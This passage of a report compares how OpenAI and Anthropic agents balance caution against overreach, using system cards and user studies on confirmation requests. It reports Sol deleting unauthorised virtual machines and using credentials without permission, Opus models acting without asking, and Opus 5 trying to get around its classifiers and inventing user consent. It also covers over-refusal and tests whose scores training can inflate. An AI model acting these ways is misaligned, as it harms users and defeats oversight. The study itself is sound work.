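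Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored staff using Sol. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Nobody has seen Sol reach level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan. In one level 3 example, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. In another, it used stored login credentials without the user's permission.

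OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and it found stronger effects when the system prompt stressed persistence. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect of instructions, with GPT-5.5 completing more tasks that looked risky inside OpenClaw, although their test permitted those tasks.

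Both models continued the same sessions, so differences in the work users gave them can't explain the result. The comparison still doesn't identify a cause in training. The simulation was also imperfect. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Other tests showed little sign of the increase. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on finishing tasks without overwriting data, and its confirmation scores were nearly the same. Of the thirteen models tested in Asif and colleagues' long conversations, Sol had the lowest rates of over-refusal and unsafe completions. Those conversations may not include the opportunities to overstep that Sol has when a user leaves it working for hours on an open-ended coding task.

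### Fewer refusals and more unapproved actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had a lower rate of excessive refusals than other recent Claude models, but was at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without first asking for permission. In computer use, this behaviour had increased since Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour was large enough to affect its decision to release the model.

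A lower action threshold would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't offer that explanation. It lists reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback among its training methods without connecting either behaviour to a particular reward.

Anthropic's finding about refusals doesn't necessarily conflict with Asif and colleagues' results, in which Opus 4.6 looked over-cautious. Anthropic compared the model with other Claude models, while Asif and colleagues mostly compared it with models from other companies. In their test, too, the only other Claude model over-refused more often than Opus 4.6.

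Both errors reportedly became less common with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi summarises Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports that it over-refused less than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but slightly more than the more powerful Mythos 5. Reckless tool use fell significantly, and the model refused malicious computer tasks much more often, especially requests to compile information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

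If the tests measured the same things for each model, a fall in both errors suggests better judgment, not just a different action threshold. Opus 5 still tried to get around its safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases, usually to do what the user wanted. It also sometimes invented a user's consent for a destructive action in its internal reasoning.

thezvi warns against treating high scores on automated tests as proof that a model is better aligned. That caution applies especially to a company that uses similar tests while developing the model, since training can then improve the score more than the behaviour.

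Some of a model's apparent hesitancy comes from separate classifiers, which are programs that monitor exchanges and can block them. Anthropic says the classifiers for Opus 5 intervene 85% less often than those for Claude Fable 5, a related model. According to thezvi, the intervention rate on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. When a classifier stops a legitimate task halfway, the user may wrongly blame the model's training.

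OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The company doesn't report how many of the blocked requests were legitimate, so readers can't judge how much the safeguards hinder people such as the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study.

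### What a confirmation request costs the user

A developer who wants to reward an agent for asking at the right time needs to know how much an interruption burdens the user. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures that burden in time. The researchers first watched eight people supervise three agents, including ChatGPT agent, on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, participants usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one remarked that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone.

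A simplified example shows why the best schedule lies in between. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each check takes as long as one step, and the user always finds the first error. The agent then redoes everything from that step on, without further mistakes. The table gives the expected total time in steps.

| When the user checks | 5% chance of an error per step | 1% chance of an error per step |
|---|---|---|
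| Only at the end | 46.1 | 35.2 |
| Every ten steps | 40.1 | 34.6 |
| Every five steps | 40.2 | 36.9 |
| Every step | 61.5 | 60.3 |

For the less reliable agent, checking every five or ten steps reduces the time by about 13% compared with a single check at the end. For the more reliable one, checking every five steps already wastes time. A fixed reward for asking could therefore suit an agent early in training but make it ask too much once it has improved.

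Zhou and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind to choose when the agent should ask, then tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them.

The saving depends on being able to redo a step. If a calendar agent deletes the wrong appointment and notifies everyone invited, the user can restore the appointment but can't withdraw the notifications. A schedule that minimises time could put the check after the deletion, whereas OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT agent puts it before any action that affects the outside world. An agent may need some checks to limit wasted work and others to prevent harm.

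A confirmation request protects the user only if the user reads it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more. Practitioners decided what access to grant based on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were fairly comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

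How carefully developers checked also depended on trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue, so a permission system shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Training an agent with logged approvals as a reward would teach it that tired users allow almost anything. If a rejection lowered the score of the whole attempt, the agent might learn to abandon a sound plan because of one bad step.

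The study relies on what practitioners say they do, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own professional networks. But Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan whose results are consistent with theirs. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the actions that overstepped had explicit human approval. That is a problem for a reward such as Sha and colleagues', which can give full credit for a planted action if the user approves it.

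### What outsiders can't check

The published documents rarely give enough information to trace an agent's caution to its reward. The Codex cards come closest, but OpenAI gives only the direction of the reward. An outsider would also need to know its size, the reward for finishing the task and how often conflicting edits came up in training, and would need a matching model trained without the reward.

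Refusal rates can differ sharply between models from the same company. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on a set of questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for coding, and 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI uses the 30% rate to explain GPT-5.2-Thinking's lower score, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ. They could reflect different rewards, different training examples or a decision that a coding model needs less refusal training.

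Companies also tend to publish firmer numbers on harmful compliance than on excessive refusal. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reports that the model refused 100% of a set of malware requests. It also trained the model to avoid excessive refusal in borderline cases, but gives no rate for such refusals. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI gives scores for following its cybersecurity policy to three decimal places, but describes the loss of helpfulness on harmless security requests only as "minimal".
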